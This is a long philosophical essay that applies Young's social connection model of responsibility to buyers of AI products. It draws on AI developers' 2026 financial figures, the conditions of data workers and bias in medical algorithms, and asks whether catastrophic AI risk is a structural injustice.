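# The social connection model of responsibility applied to AI buyers

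## Young's model of responsibility and the AI buyer

The social connection model of responsibility is a theory in political philosophy about what people owe when their ordinary actions help sustain an injustice. The American political theorist Iris Marion Young developed it by considering shoppers in rich countries and the sweatshop workers who sew their clothes. She argued that the shoppers share a responsibility to help change the system that connects them to the workers, although they are not to blame for the injustice.

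Paying for artificial intelligence raises a similar puzzle. Suppose a customer subscribes to an AI assistant and uses it to draft letters and check spreadsheets. She means no harm and does none with the assistant. Her fee still adds to the revenue of a company that is competing with others to build ever more powerful systems, in a race that executives and researchers at those companies have called dangerous. It is hard to see what she could be guilty of, but also hard to accept that she has no connection to the race.

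The term "AI buyer" here covers anyone who pays for AI products. Some are individual subscribers, some are firms that pay for hundreds of staff accounts or build a model into their own software, and some are public bodies such as hospitals and ministries. They differ enormously in how much they spend and how much influence they have over the seller. People who use only free versions are not AI buyers, though their use may also be worth something to the company that provides it.

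AI developers, the companies that sell to AI buyers, train the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The AI race is the competition among them to build more capable models sooner. A developer that spends an extra six months on safety tests may lose customers and investors to a rival, so each has a reason to be less careful than it would be without competitors. The race can continue even if no one wants the worst outcome people fear from it. That outcome is catastrophic harm, meaning a sudden or irreversible loss on a vast scale, such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control over AI.

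### The sweatshop case

In the mid-1990s activists in the United States and Europe began to campaign outside shops that sold Gap, Disney and Nike goods. They handed out leaflets describing the factories where the goods were made and called on shoppers to do something about them. In the academic year 1999–2000, student groups on hundreds of campuses held rallies, occupied administration buildings or went on hunger strike over the factories that supplied their universities' sportswear. Many of the people they addressed thought the demand absurd. In *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice*, Young (2004) described their objection that people who work and study in Chicago did not cause the conditions in Bangkok or Manila and do not control whoever did. She thought the objectors were right under the usual understanding of responsibility, so she looked for a different one.

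The working conditions were not in doubt. Most of the workers are women, some of them 13 or 14 years old. In peak season they work ten to sixteen hours a day, often in hot rooms with blocked exits, and those who try to form a union risk dismissal or a beating. But a long chain of companies separates the person who wears the shirt from the person who made it. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) follows one chain that the economists Kimberly Elliott and Richard Freeman had documented. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought finished clothes from an importer. The importer passed the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines, who hired a local contractor. The contractor divided the work among many small factories and, beyond them, women sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. The workers' wages often came to less than 6 per cent of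 the retail price.

Almost everyone along such a chain has an excuse, usually that outside pressure leaves them little choice. The factory owner says that competitors will undersell him if he raises wages or installs ventilation. The exporter has to satisfy the brand. The government says that it must compete with other poor states for foreign investment, so it exempts whole export zones from tax and labour rules. Young found considerable truth in these excuses, but no owner has to beat his workers or refuse them bathroom breaks to stay competitive. She did not object to punishing owners who break the law. But punishment does not change the incentives, and she expected two more factories to open elsewhere for each one that closed.

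AI developers often make the clothing subcontractor's argument when they say they must release their next model because a less careful rival will otherwise get there first. Their excuse ought to be harder to accept, though, because the harshest competition in AI falls on the largest and best-funded firms in the chain. In the clothing trade, it falls on small firms that are close to insolvency and have little power over the system.

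### What makes an injustice structural

Young called the wrong in the sweatshop case a structural injustice. In *Two forms of responsibility*, the philosopher Valentin Beck (2020) quotes the definition from her last book. Such an injustice arises wherever "social processes put large groups of persons under systematic threat of domination or deprivation" of what they need to develop and use their abilities, while the same processes give other people power over them or a wide range of opportunities.

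The phrase "social processes" distinguishes structural injustice from one person's misdeed and from deliberate repression by a state. Many people pursue their own aims within accepted rules, and their combined actions cause the harm. Young (2003) illustrates this in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* with the story of Sandy, a single mother and sales clerk whose building a developer has bought to turn into condominiums. Flats near her job cost too much. She spends her savings on a car so that she can live further out, finds a small flat forty-five minutes' drive from work, and then learns that the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent. She no longer has the money, and she faces homelessness. The developer, the landlords and the young professionals who want to live downtown have all acted within the law and customs of their city.

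"Large groups" matters because a city with that kind of housing market will predictably put many people in Sandy's position. "Systematic threat" means that people can suffer the injustice before the worst has happened to them, as Sandy does when the eviction date approaches. This is perhaps the most useful phrase in the definition for AI, since the gravest harms that people fear from the race lie in the future. "Domination or deprivation" names the harm. Young objected to unfair limits and what they do to people's chances, not to limits in general, since every structure limits what people can do.

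AI fits the second half of the definition least well. Sweatshops make some people worse off while others get cheap clothes and large profits. A catastrophe that killed buyers, developers and bystanders would have no such winners, at least once it happened. The hardest question about applying Young's model to the AI race is whether the definition covers such a catastrophe.

### Liability, and why it runs out

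Young called the usual view of responsibility the liability model. It comes from legal reasoning, but people also use it in everyday morality. Holding someone responsible under this model requires showing that their action caused the harm, that they acted voluntarily, and that they knew enough about what they were doing. Coercion or excusable ignorance weakens or defeats the case. The responsible party can be a company or a government, as long as it acts as a single agent. Young also included strict liability in this model, under which people must answer for damage even if they are not at fault, as when their property accidentally damages someone else's. In both versions, the aim is mostly to punish or to win compensation for something already done, and finding one party guilty usually absolves the other suspects.

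The AI subscriber is not liable under this test. She pays voluntarily, and she may well have read that the AI race is dangerous. But nobody can trace a particular decision by a developer, let alone a particular accident, back to her monthly fee, and a future catastrophe has not yet caused any harm to trace. The trouble is that the liability model's inquiry ends there. Young thought it was usually wrong to blame people so distant from a harm, but equally wrong to let them say it has nothing to do with them.

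Her alternative, the social connection model, holds that everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice has a responsibility to work towards changing those processes. The responsibility comes from participating in a structure in a way that helps to keep it going. To explain why participation should matter without fault, Young borrowed an argument from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. People who base their plans on what others will do are already taking those others into account in practice, so they cannot consistently disown them when those others make a claim. A shopper looking for a cheap sweatshirt relies on everyone who keeps it cheap, including the manager who decided against smoke detectors. An AI buyer similarly relies on engineers, data centres and investors. She does not rely on the bystanders whom a catastrophe would strike, so O'Neill's argument applies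 to them less easily than to garment workers.

This put Young between two established positions on who owes justice to whom. John Rawls and David Miller held that people owe justice only to members of their own political community. Utilitarians such as Peter Singer hold that everyone owes the same to every human being, however distant. For Young, obligations of justice arise from social connections, and trade creates those connections across borders. A buyer in Lisbon can therefore share responsibility for what a developer in California does, though the two have different governments and the buyer does not owe every stranger the same effort.

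### The five features

Young marked the social connection model off from liability by five features.

1. It does not isolate culprits. The thugs who beat garment workers are guilty of crimes, and so are the managers who hired them, but their guilt does not release the brand whose goods the factory makes or the people who buy those goods. In the same way, a court that found an AI developer reckless would not have settled what the developer's customers ought to do.

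2. It judges background conditions. Liability assumes that the normal state of affairs is acceptable and looks for someone who departed from it. In a structural injustice the normal state of affairs is part of the problem, and most people uphold it out of habit. Young's examples include the fashion seasons, and companies that spend more on their image than on the people who make the clothes. For an AI buyer, the habit to examine might be that of moving to whichever model came out on top this month, which is sensible shopping and also one of the things that pays developers to hurry.

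3. It looks forward more than back. A robbery is over by the time the police arrive, whereas a sweatshop economy goes on producing harm until people change it. Its history still matters, mainly because it helps them to see how the system works. An AI buyer on this view spends less time on whether she did wrong by subscribing last year than on what she should do while the race continues.

4. Participants share the responsibility. Here Young drew on the philosopher Larry May. A corporation can be responsible for something although no single member is. Shared responsibility, by contrast, falls on each person individually, but only in part, because nobody can separate out what his or her own contribution produced. No subscriber can point to the piece of a new model that her fee paid for, and that does not reduce her part to nothing.

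5. They can discharge it only through collective action. A lone shopper who refuses every suspect garment will not change a single factory. For Young, taking responsibility means persuading other people and organising with them to alter the rules, sometimes through the state and sometimes by other means. An AI buyer who quietly cancels her subscription has therefore not yet done what the model requires, while one who joins other customers to press developers for safer practices has at least begun.

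Because participants share responsibility in Young's model, victims can have a part in it too. Young thought that garment workers, who know the factories and have the most at stake, ought to organise against the conditions they suffer, with support from people in safer positions. On the liability model, that would sound like blaming the victim. On Young's model, an AI buyer does not escape responsibility merely because a catastrophe would kill her along with everybody else.

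Young described the new kind of responsibility as an addition to liability, under which owners, managers and to some extent governments answer for what they have done. She also had a practical reason for keeping the two apart. People who are accused defend themselves and look for someone else to accuse, and in a structural injustice there is always someone else. She thought shoe buyers were right to be indignant if activists held them personally guilty of sweatshops, and that they would be more likely to respond to an appeal to help change the system. That claim is as much about psychology as ethics, and not everyone accepts it. The review essay *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* defends both blame and the liability model.

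### Where the idea came from

Young took the idea of responsibility without guilt from Hannah Arendt, the German-born political thinker who wrote about what Germans had to answer for after Nazism. Arendt distinguished a person's guilt for her own acts from a political responsibility for things she has not done, which she bears as a member of a community she cannot simply leave. Young kept this distinction, along with Arendt's broad sense of "political", which includes people acting together in public as well as governments. But she thought Arendt was wrong to ground the responsibility in belonging to a nation. In her view, people acquire it from the economic and social ties through which they affect one another, and they set up political institutions partly to meet it.

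Beck disputes that Arendt's work supports Young's sharp distinction between responsibility and blame. He points out that Arendt sometimes used "guilt" and "responsibility" interchangeably. In lecture manuscripts that Young did not cite, Arendt also treated collective responsibility as a form of liability, on the basis of which others could claim reparations from a state and its citizens. If he is right, the distinction has to rest on Young's own arguments.

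Young developed those arguments over about three years. In her 2003 lecture at the University of Kansas, which she built around Sandy's search for a home, she spoke of "political responsibility". She used the same term in her 2004 article on sweatshops, although the Carnegie Council's short summary, *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice*, dated March 2004, already uses "social connection". By 2005 Young was using that term herself.

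Young's list of features also changed. In 2003 and 2004 it included people's discretion over how they meet their responsibility, and it put joining with others under the heading of sharing. In 2005 Young dropped discretion and made collective action a separate feature. Under the earlier list, an AI buyer could choose a response that suited her, but under the later one she could not meet her responsibility entirely alone.

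The 2005 paper was a shortened version and did not discuss how much each participant owes. The full text, *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), adds a final part on that question, where Young's four considerations for dividing responsibility are power, privilege, interest and the ability to act collectively. Young became too ill to finish her book *Responsibility for Justice*, which was published in 2011 and includes a chapter on Arendt and another on the social connection model. None of these works discusses AI, but Young believed that her model applied to every structural injustice, local or global, and other writers have since applied it to climate change and the legacy of colonialism.

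### What a judge of AI buyers has to settle

Applying Young's model to AI buyers takes several steps, and a negative answer at an early step can make the later ones pointless. The first is to establish how a purchase contributes to the AI race, since a buyer whose money and demand made no difference to developers would hardly be participating in it. The second is to ask whether the risk of catastrophe is a structural injustice. If it is not, the model may cover only the race's more ordinary harms, or may need substantial revision before it covers catastrophic risk. The third is to decide whether a single purchase is enough to make someone responsible, and to answer critics who think participation is the wrong test.

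Some developers and perhaps some buyers may be liable in the traditional sense, but that blame is separate from the forward-looking responsibility in the social connection model. Anyone applying the model still has to judge how much of this responsibility falls on a student with one subscription and how much on a ministry with a large contract, and what each can usefully do, first alone and then with others. They also have to decide which demands on AI buyers the model can support.

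## How buyers' money and demand reach AI developers

When the subscriber pays $20 a month for an AI assistant, her money helps to run the computers that answer her and to train the next model. It also adds to the sales record that the developer shows to investors. The way she and other customers use the assistant gives the developer some idea of what to build next. How much this matters to the AI race depends on how badly developers need money and customers. Outsiders could mostly only guess at that until October 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts to sell shares to the public. Press reports on OpenAI's finances have since made a rough comparison possible.

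### Who pays, and how much

Most headlines about developers' sales quote a run rate, which is a projection that scales recent revenue up to a full year, not a year's audited sales. Forlini (2026) explained in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the recent period can be a quarter, a month or even a single day, and that OpenAI would not comment on how it calculates its run rate. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage.

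Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its run-rate revenue was about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that OpenAI's was close to $50 billion at the end of September. Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that it was still $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook. Part of the gap comes from accounting differences. Anthropic includes sales through cloud companies in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

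Quarterly revenue is a firmer measure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes Anthropic's figures from its amended prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares. OpenAI's figures come from unnamed people, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* gives Anthropic's cash holdings.

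| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Latest run rate | about $81bn, end of October (company filing) | $50bn, end of November (unnamed sources) |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96bn (company filing, unaudited) | $10bn (unnamed source) |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567m (company filing, unaudited) | $10.9bn (unnamed source) |
| Money in hand | $112.4bn in cash and $19.3bn in short-term investments, end of June (company filing) | more than $130bn, end of September (company statement) |
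| Promised spending, nearly all on computing | $900.9bn, of which $451.6bn by the end of 2030 (company filing) | around $750bn by the end of the decade (press report) |

The money in the last row pays for data centres. Developers mostly do not own the buildings and chips they use. They commit to years of payments to cloud companies and chip suppliers, which rely on those commitments when they build. Some of Anthropic's agreements are conditional, so it could end up paying less than the full amount.

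Firms provide most of the money. Business customers who pay by usage provided about $13.1 billion, or 80 per cent, of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September, and about 250 brought in at least $10 million each (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, 2026). The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue over nine months, an average of some $1.7 billion each.

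OpenAI has a much larger consumer business. It told investors in November that about 100 million customers pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users. *Is it finally time to boycott ChatGPT?* (Waite, 2026) gives a figure of 50 million paying subscribers for late February. Even so, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says that business customers now bring in most of its revenue. That is plausible, because if all 100 million paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year, a little under half the run rate.

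### From the fee to the next model

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, or 55 per cent of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A year earlier, its computing had cost twice what customers paid. Kahn put the cost of serving customers in the same six months of 2026 at $2.4 billion, which leaves about $6.5 billion for all other computing, including training new models. If the subscriber's $240 a year were divided in the same proportions as Anthropic's total revenue, about $35 would go to serving customers, about $97 to other computing, and the rest to salaries and everything else.

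The split is rough. Kahn also puts the cost of computing and infrastructure for research at $9.7 billion, which is more than the $8.95 billion total, so one of the figures must cover something other than its label suggests. Subscribers on a flat fee may also cost more or less to serve than firms that pay by usage. But on either figure, serving customers made up the smaller part of computing costs.

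The quarterly accounts give another estimate of how much customers finance development. From July to September, Anthropic's revenue covered about 97 per cent of its operating costs, including research. Its operating loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching scheme, without which it would have made a profit. OpenAI spent about $21 billion and earned $10 billion, so its customers covered a little under half of its costs. At Anthropic, at least, customers now pay for research as well as the product.

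Some of what a customer pays one AI developer goes to another. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes how Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Anthropic has promised about $121 billion to Google's cloud business alone, so a buyer who moves from Google to Anthropic because she trusts Anthropic more still sends Google some of her money.

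### Revenue as evidence for investors

Anthropic has promised to spend about eleven times its run-rate revenue, and OpenAI has promised to spend fifteen times its own. Neither company can cover this from current sales, so each has to persuade lenders and shareholders that sales will keep growing, and its current customers are its best evidence for that.

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It said that its annualised revenue had just passed $47 billion and that the money would help it expand computing to meet growing demand. Investors were therefore paying about $20 for each dollar of annualised revenue, which makes sense only if they expected revenue to grow a great deal. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimated that to justify the valuation, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and would have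 to keep 40 to 50 cents of each dollar after the direct cost of providing the service. In November Anthropic raised another $81 billion by selling shares to the public, an amount equal to its annualised revenue at the time.

OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September and then stopped growing. The Journal's unnamed sources said this was largely because its next major release, GPT-6.2, disappointed customers. OpenAI has since cut the size of its latest funding round and its target valuation. Forlini suggested that slowing revenue could be one reason it was struggling to raise the $20 billion it still wanted. On 4 December, after the report of flat sales, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, fell 12 per cent, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 8 per cent.

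This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because Nvidia's chief executive had faced a hostile Senate hearing the day before and investors had been growing nervous about AI spending for months. No developer had cancelled a data centre because of the news. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* notes that even a long slowdown at OpenAI would not necessarily mean that demand for chips was collapsing, though investors might ask whether spending on infrastructure was growing faster than the revenue to support it. Customers' spending seems to have affected the terms on which OpenAI could raise money. It is harder to say whether it affected how fast OpenAI trains models, since a company with $130 billion in hand can go some time without responding to a bad quarter.

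### Demand as a guide to what to build

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales in 2026, partly because of its tools that write software, and OpenAI responded by competing for the same customers. It made what the Journal called an aggressive push to sell coding and office products to firms. It cut prices, and in October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for high-volume work such as processing invoices. It is now preparing models for cybersecurity. Customers' spending with Anthropic had already shown OpenAI which of these products they wanted.

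Customers can also change their minds quickly, which may speed up the race more than any single dollar they spend. Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of its computing bill however little its customers use. It told investors in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. These large fixed bills give Anthropic another reason to avoid releasing a weak model or a late one. The sales figures show customers reacting to a poor model, but it is a guess that they would react as sharply to a late one.

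Anthropic has been trying to reduce the mismatch by offering firms cheaper usage if they sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend. These contracts reduce the monthly pressure to win the customer again and give lenders more secure revenue to lend against. It is not obvious whether a firm that worries about the race should prefer such a contract to buying without a commitment.

Some buyers are AI developers that pay for a competitor's model and use its outputs to help train their own, a practice known as distillation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic has been working to limit it. These purchases bring the seller revenue while also speeding up the buyer's own AI development.

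### The case that buyers matter little

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that customers make much difference, because developers have so much money. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, and its cash at the end of June equalled 80 per cent of that sum. After a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had spent very little. If OpenAI wanted another billion dollars, it could sell shares. The subscriber's $240 would then spare existing shareholders a tiny dilution, and research would go ahead on the same schedule. Google needs her money even less, since it can pay for its models out of advertising.

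Investment in AI developers seems to depend on customers as a body, because shares sell for what investors expect customers to spend. A developer can raise money in place of revenue for a year or two, but only by pointing to later revenue. Anthropic's holdings at the end of June and the proceeds of its share sale add up to about $213 billion, less than half of what it has promised to spend by the end of 2030. Flat sales have already made investors less patient with OpenAI, whose funding round was reduced. This is much weaker evidence that an individual subscriber matters, since investors who look at a revenue run rate to the nearest billion can't tell whether it includes her.

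The sceptic can also argue from scarce computing capacity. If a developer has more customers than its machines can serve, each one who leaves makes room for another, and sales stay the same. Asianet Newsable and Rijo both report that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. This spending is a sign of such a shortage. 22V Research (2026), which writes for investors, took demand as given and projected Anthropic's revenue from the computing it had contracted for. On that assumption, a customer's departure would not change the forecast.

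But a company that rents extra machines at a premium is adding capacity to serve its customers rather than turning them away. If some of them left, it could rent fewer machines, so their demand did affect how much computing it used. A developer could also use machines freed by cancellations for training instead of giving them to other customers, in which case the people who cancelled would be helping its research for a while. The computing shortage is also unlikely to be general. OpenAI cut its prices during 2026 and its sales still stalled in October and November, which is hard to reconcile with customers waiting for access.

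Developers may race for reasons that customers do not control. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to speed up the development of better AI, and he reports its claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. This motive is tied to revenue, since losing to rivals partly means losing customers to them, but it suggests that a developer would keep racing even in a year of poor sales. A developer may also slow down when sales are strong, as Anthropic did when it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns while struggling to meet demand.

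Subscribers have even less influence over rivalry between states. In February 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after a dispute over the limits Anthropic set on military use in negotiations for a $200 million contract. OpenAI made a deal with the Department of War instead. During the dispute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. Anthropic could easily replace the government as a customer, since the disputed contract equals about 0.25 per cent of its present run rate, and its sales kept growing after the order. But a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead of another country's can support the race in ways other than buying their products, and it would still want this if every individual subscriber cancelled.

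It is therefore uncertain how much of the pace of AI development comes from revenue, how much from investment and how much from governments. PitchBook and 22V Research estimated what Anthropic might earn or be worth, but their estimates don't show how much more slowly a company would train models on half the income. The three sources also influence one another, because investors treat revenue as a forecast and governments back the companies that look likely to win, so any exact division would be a guess.

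### What one buyer's share amounts to

Dividing what a buyer spends by the developer's run rate gives her share of its revenue.

| Buyer | Yearly spending | Share of Anthropic's $81bn | Share of OpenAI's $50bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subscriber at $20 a month | $240 | 3 billionths | 4.8 billionths |
| A firm with 500 accounts at the same price | $120,000 | 1.5 millionths | 2.4 millionths |
| A firm or public body with a large contract | $10 million | 0.012 per cent | 0.02 per cent |

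The weaknesses of run rates hardly matter here. Multiplying each company's third-quarter revenue by four gives about $68 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, which raises the subscriber's share to 3.5 billionths and 6 billionths respectively. Her share is still far too small for anyone at either company to notice if she left. The $10 million contract is one part in 8,100 of Anthropic's run rate and one part in 5,000 of OpenAI's, which is small, but keeping it might well be part of somebody's job.

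A buyer's influence may differ from its share of a developer's income. If other customers take its place, its effect on the pace could be close to nothing, whatever its share. Its effect could also be larger than its share, because investors look at more than total revenue. Anthropic told investors how many customers had passed certain levels of spending. A firm that spends $100,000 a year provides about one millionth of the run rate, but it is one of 11,900 customers in that count. The buyer with the $10 million contract is one of only about 250 at its level, and if it is a well-known hospital or ministry, other institutions may take its choice as a recommendation.

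The division also leaves out how purchases combine. ChatGPT's paying customers together may provide close to half of OpenAI's revenue, although none provides more than a few billionths. Calculating a customer's share does not settle whether so small a contribution can make them responsible. Anthropic's five largest customers, by contrast, each account on average for about 5 per cent of its revenue, and Anthropic warned investors that some large customers could reduce or stop their spending.

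## Whether a risk of catastrophe is a structural injustice

Customers collectively help pay for the AI race, but under Young's model they share a responsibility to change it only if the race is a structural injustice. Some of its effects look much like the sweatshops she wrote about, but a catastrophe is harder to fit into her definition.

### Data workers and biased software

Before a model can learn from text or images, people often have to label or correct them. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) finds these workers' conditions strikingly similar to those in the factories Young describes. She relies on *Feeding the Machine* (2024), a book by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant based on years of field research. Many of the workers are in East Africa and South-East Asia. They have very short contracts, work long hours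 and earn a subsistence wage or less. Buddeberg also lists child labour, harassment and constant surveillance. The work needs little equipment, so employers can easily move it to another country.

Young's whole definition applies here. Companies look for cheap data as clothing brands look for cheap sewing, and the pressure falls on people with few other ways to earn a living. AI developers save money and their customers get a cheaper product. According to Buddeberg, very few customers know how much human labour goes into the product, because the companies deliberately hide this. She also thinks AI buyers are in a more awkward position than clothes shoppers. Most people in rich countries could buy fewer clothes and still have what they need, but AI has spread so widely that they can hardly avoid it.

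Lin and Chen's *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (2022) makes a similar case about biased medical software. One widely used algorithm estimated patients' health needs from the cost of their care. Health systems spend less on Black patients, partly because of poverty and discrimination, so the algorithm tended to underestimate their needs. Its designer need not have intended this. Many other choices contribute to the same kind of bias. Developers have taken most of their medical training data from three American states. US funders spend 3.4 times as much on research per patient for cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects White people, as for sickle cell anaemia, which is about as severe and mostly affects Black people.

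Lin and Chen conclude that nearly everyone in the system shares responsibility for this bias, from chief executives to ordinary people who use AI services or let others decide how to build them. They also describe a system that did better. Its designers wanted to know why poorer patients and patients of colour report worse knee pain than others whose X-rays look the same to a doctor. They trained it on patients' own reports of pain instead of doctors' readings, and it accounted for much more of the difference in pain.

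Low pay and biased scores are distributive harms, meaning that some groups lose while others benefit. An AI buyer can work on them whatever she believes about catastrophe. But they are only partly harms of the AI race. A hospital's scoring tool may come from a company outside the race, and developers could pay every data worker well while still hurrying to release dangerous models.

### Who gains if everyone loses

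Young's definition of structural injustice seems to require that some people benefit from the processes that put others at risk. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt is not in the factory when it catches fire, but an AI catastrophe might kill the buyer along with the developer's engineers and shareholders, leaving no one who benefits.

But the definition does not require the gain to outlast the harm. Young wrote that the processes enable some people to flourish "at the same time" as they endanger others, and the AI race is already helping some people flourish. Anthropic's shareholders own a company that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars, its staff earn salaries, and its customers get their reports written faster. They keep all this if no catastrophe comes, and even if one does, they will have had years of benefit that a person with no internet connection did not have.

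Many possible catastrophes would also leave survivors, who would not all fare equally. The financial crisis of 2007–2009 is a useful comparison. *Economic contagion and a pro-poor social epidemiology* (Moellendorf 2021) traces its spread from the American mortgage market to countries whose people had no part in the lending. Private investment in the developing world fell by nearly 70 per cent from its 2007 peak. The World Bank expected the crisis to leave 64 million more people living on less than $1.25 a day by the end of 2010, and estimated that between 30,000 and 50,000 children in sub-Saharan Africa may have died of malnutrition in 2009 because of it. According to the economist Emmanuel Saez, the richest 1 per cent of Americans took 91 per cent of the growth in their country's recovery between 2009 and 2012.

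Moellendorf thinks this poverty is plausibly a structural injustice. The homeowner who refinanced and the broker who arranged the loan did not directly cause it, but their actions combined with many others under the existing rules to produce it. An AI disaster that brought down banks or power grids would probably also harm poor countries and poor people more, since rich ones have more to fall back on. So the absence of winners is a problem for calling a catastrophe a structural injustice only in the most extreme cases, such as human extinction.

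### A harm that may never come

No one has yet died in an AI catastrophe, and perhaps no one ever will. Young's definition partly allows for this because it requires only a threat, such as Sandy's approaching eviction. But anyone who doubted that threat could count the evictions in her city, whereas there are no past AI catastrophes to count, so a claim that the threat from AI is systematic has to rest on an account of how the race produces it.

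Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, offer part of that account. Analysts had mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system maliciously, and accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought both categories drew attention to the last step before the harm, and they wanted analysts to look also at structure, meaning how technology shapes people's incentives and how competition shapes technology. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. On one disputed view, its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war even though the trains ran as intended.

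They also discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

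In the Uber case, competition led engineers to give up a safeguard they already had. But this is one death at one company, and it gives little idea how often developers of much more powerful systems would make the same choice or how bad the result would be. The case supports the claim that the race endangers people in the ordinary course of business, which is roughly what "systematic" means, but it does not show that the danger is catastrophic.

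Young's definition also counts domination as a harm, and domination can exist even if nothing terrible happens. Political philosophers often give the example of a slave with a kind master. The master never beats him, but he could, and the slave could not stop him. A few companies now decide how much danger from AI everyone else will live with, and most people cannot refuse. On this view, the bystander already has a complaint, even if no disaster follows. This argument is better than claiming that a disaster that never happened has deprived her of something. But by the same reasoning, an airline dominates everyone under its flight paths, so the argument needs some way to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

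### Sharing out a risk

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), which discusses AI systems that act on a user's behalf, draws on philosophical work about the ethics of exposing people to risk. Anyone who makes risky decisions on behalf of others owes them a duty of care, and breaches it by showing too little concern for their interests. Some risks are still reasonable. Every driver puts other people in danger, for example, but few of those people think the driver wrongs them just by driving.

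People may tolerate the risks of driving for several reasons. Most people travel by car or rely on goods delivered by road, so the people who bear the risk are largely the people who benefit. Drivers must pass a test and obey rules that voters can change. And a driver's mistake may kill a few people but cannot kill everyone.

The AI race does badly on all of these. OpenAI's figures imply that about 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, so roughly six in seven people do not. Some of them use a competitor's product, and others may benefit indirectly if AI helps doctors detect fatal diseases earlier, as its supporters hope. But a farmer in rural Mozambique has so far gained very little from the race, and she has no vote in the country where most of the leading developers are based. Yet she faces the same risk of dying in an AI catastrophe that kills everyone as the chief executive of OpenAI,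 who has a great deal of money and influence in return for his share of the danger.

The best argument for treating catastrophic risk as a distributive harm is that people distribute risk through their decisions, much as they distribute income. A risk that is equal for everyone can still be unfair if only some people chose it and profit from it. Under Young's model, the buyers who help to pay for the AI race would then share a responsibility to change the conditions under which it endangers others.

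The argument covers only part of what seems wrong with the race. If developers shared their profits with the whole world and an elected global assembly approved every new model, most of the unfairness would disappear, but the chance of human extinction could stay just as high. Someone who still objected would be objecting to recklessness, and Young's idea of structural injustice hardly applies to a danger that people have chosen fairly and together.

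Future people have no say in the race, though they might inherit medicines and wealth from it or lose everything. This supports the argument better if humanity survives but permanently loses control over AI than if everyone dies, because people would then be born after others had given away their power to shape the world. If a catastrophe killed everyone now alive, there would be no later generations for it to wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether never existing can be a loss to anybody.

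### Catastrophes that happen once

Forward-looking responsibility requires something that can still be changed. Garment campaigners could still demand safer factories after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, but after human extinction there would be no campaigners and nothing to reform.

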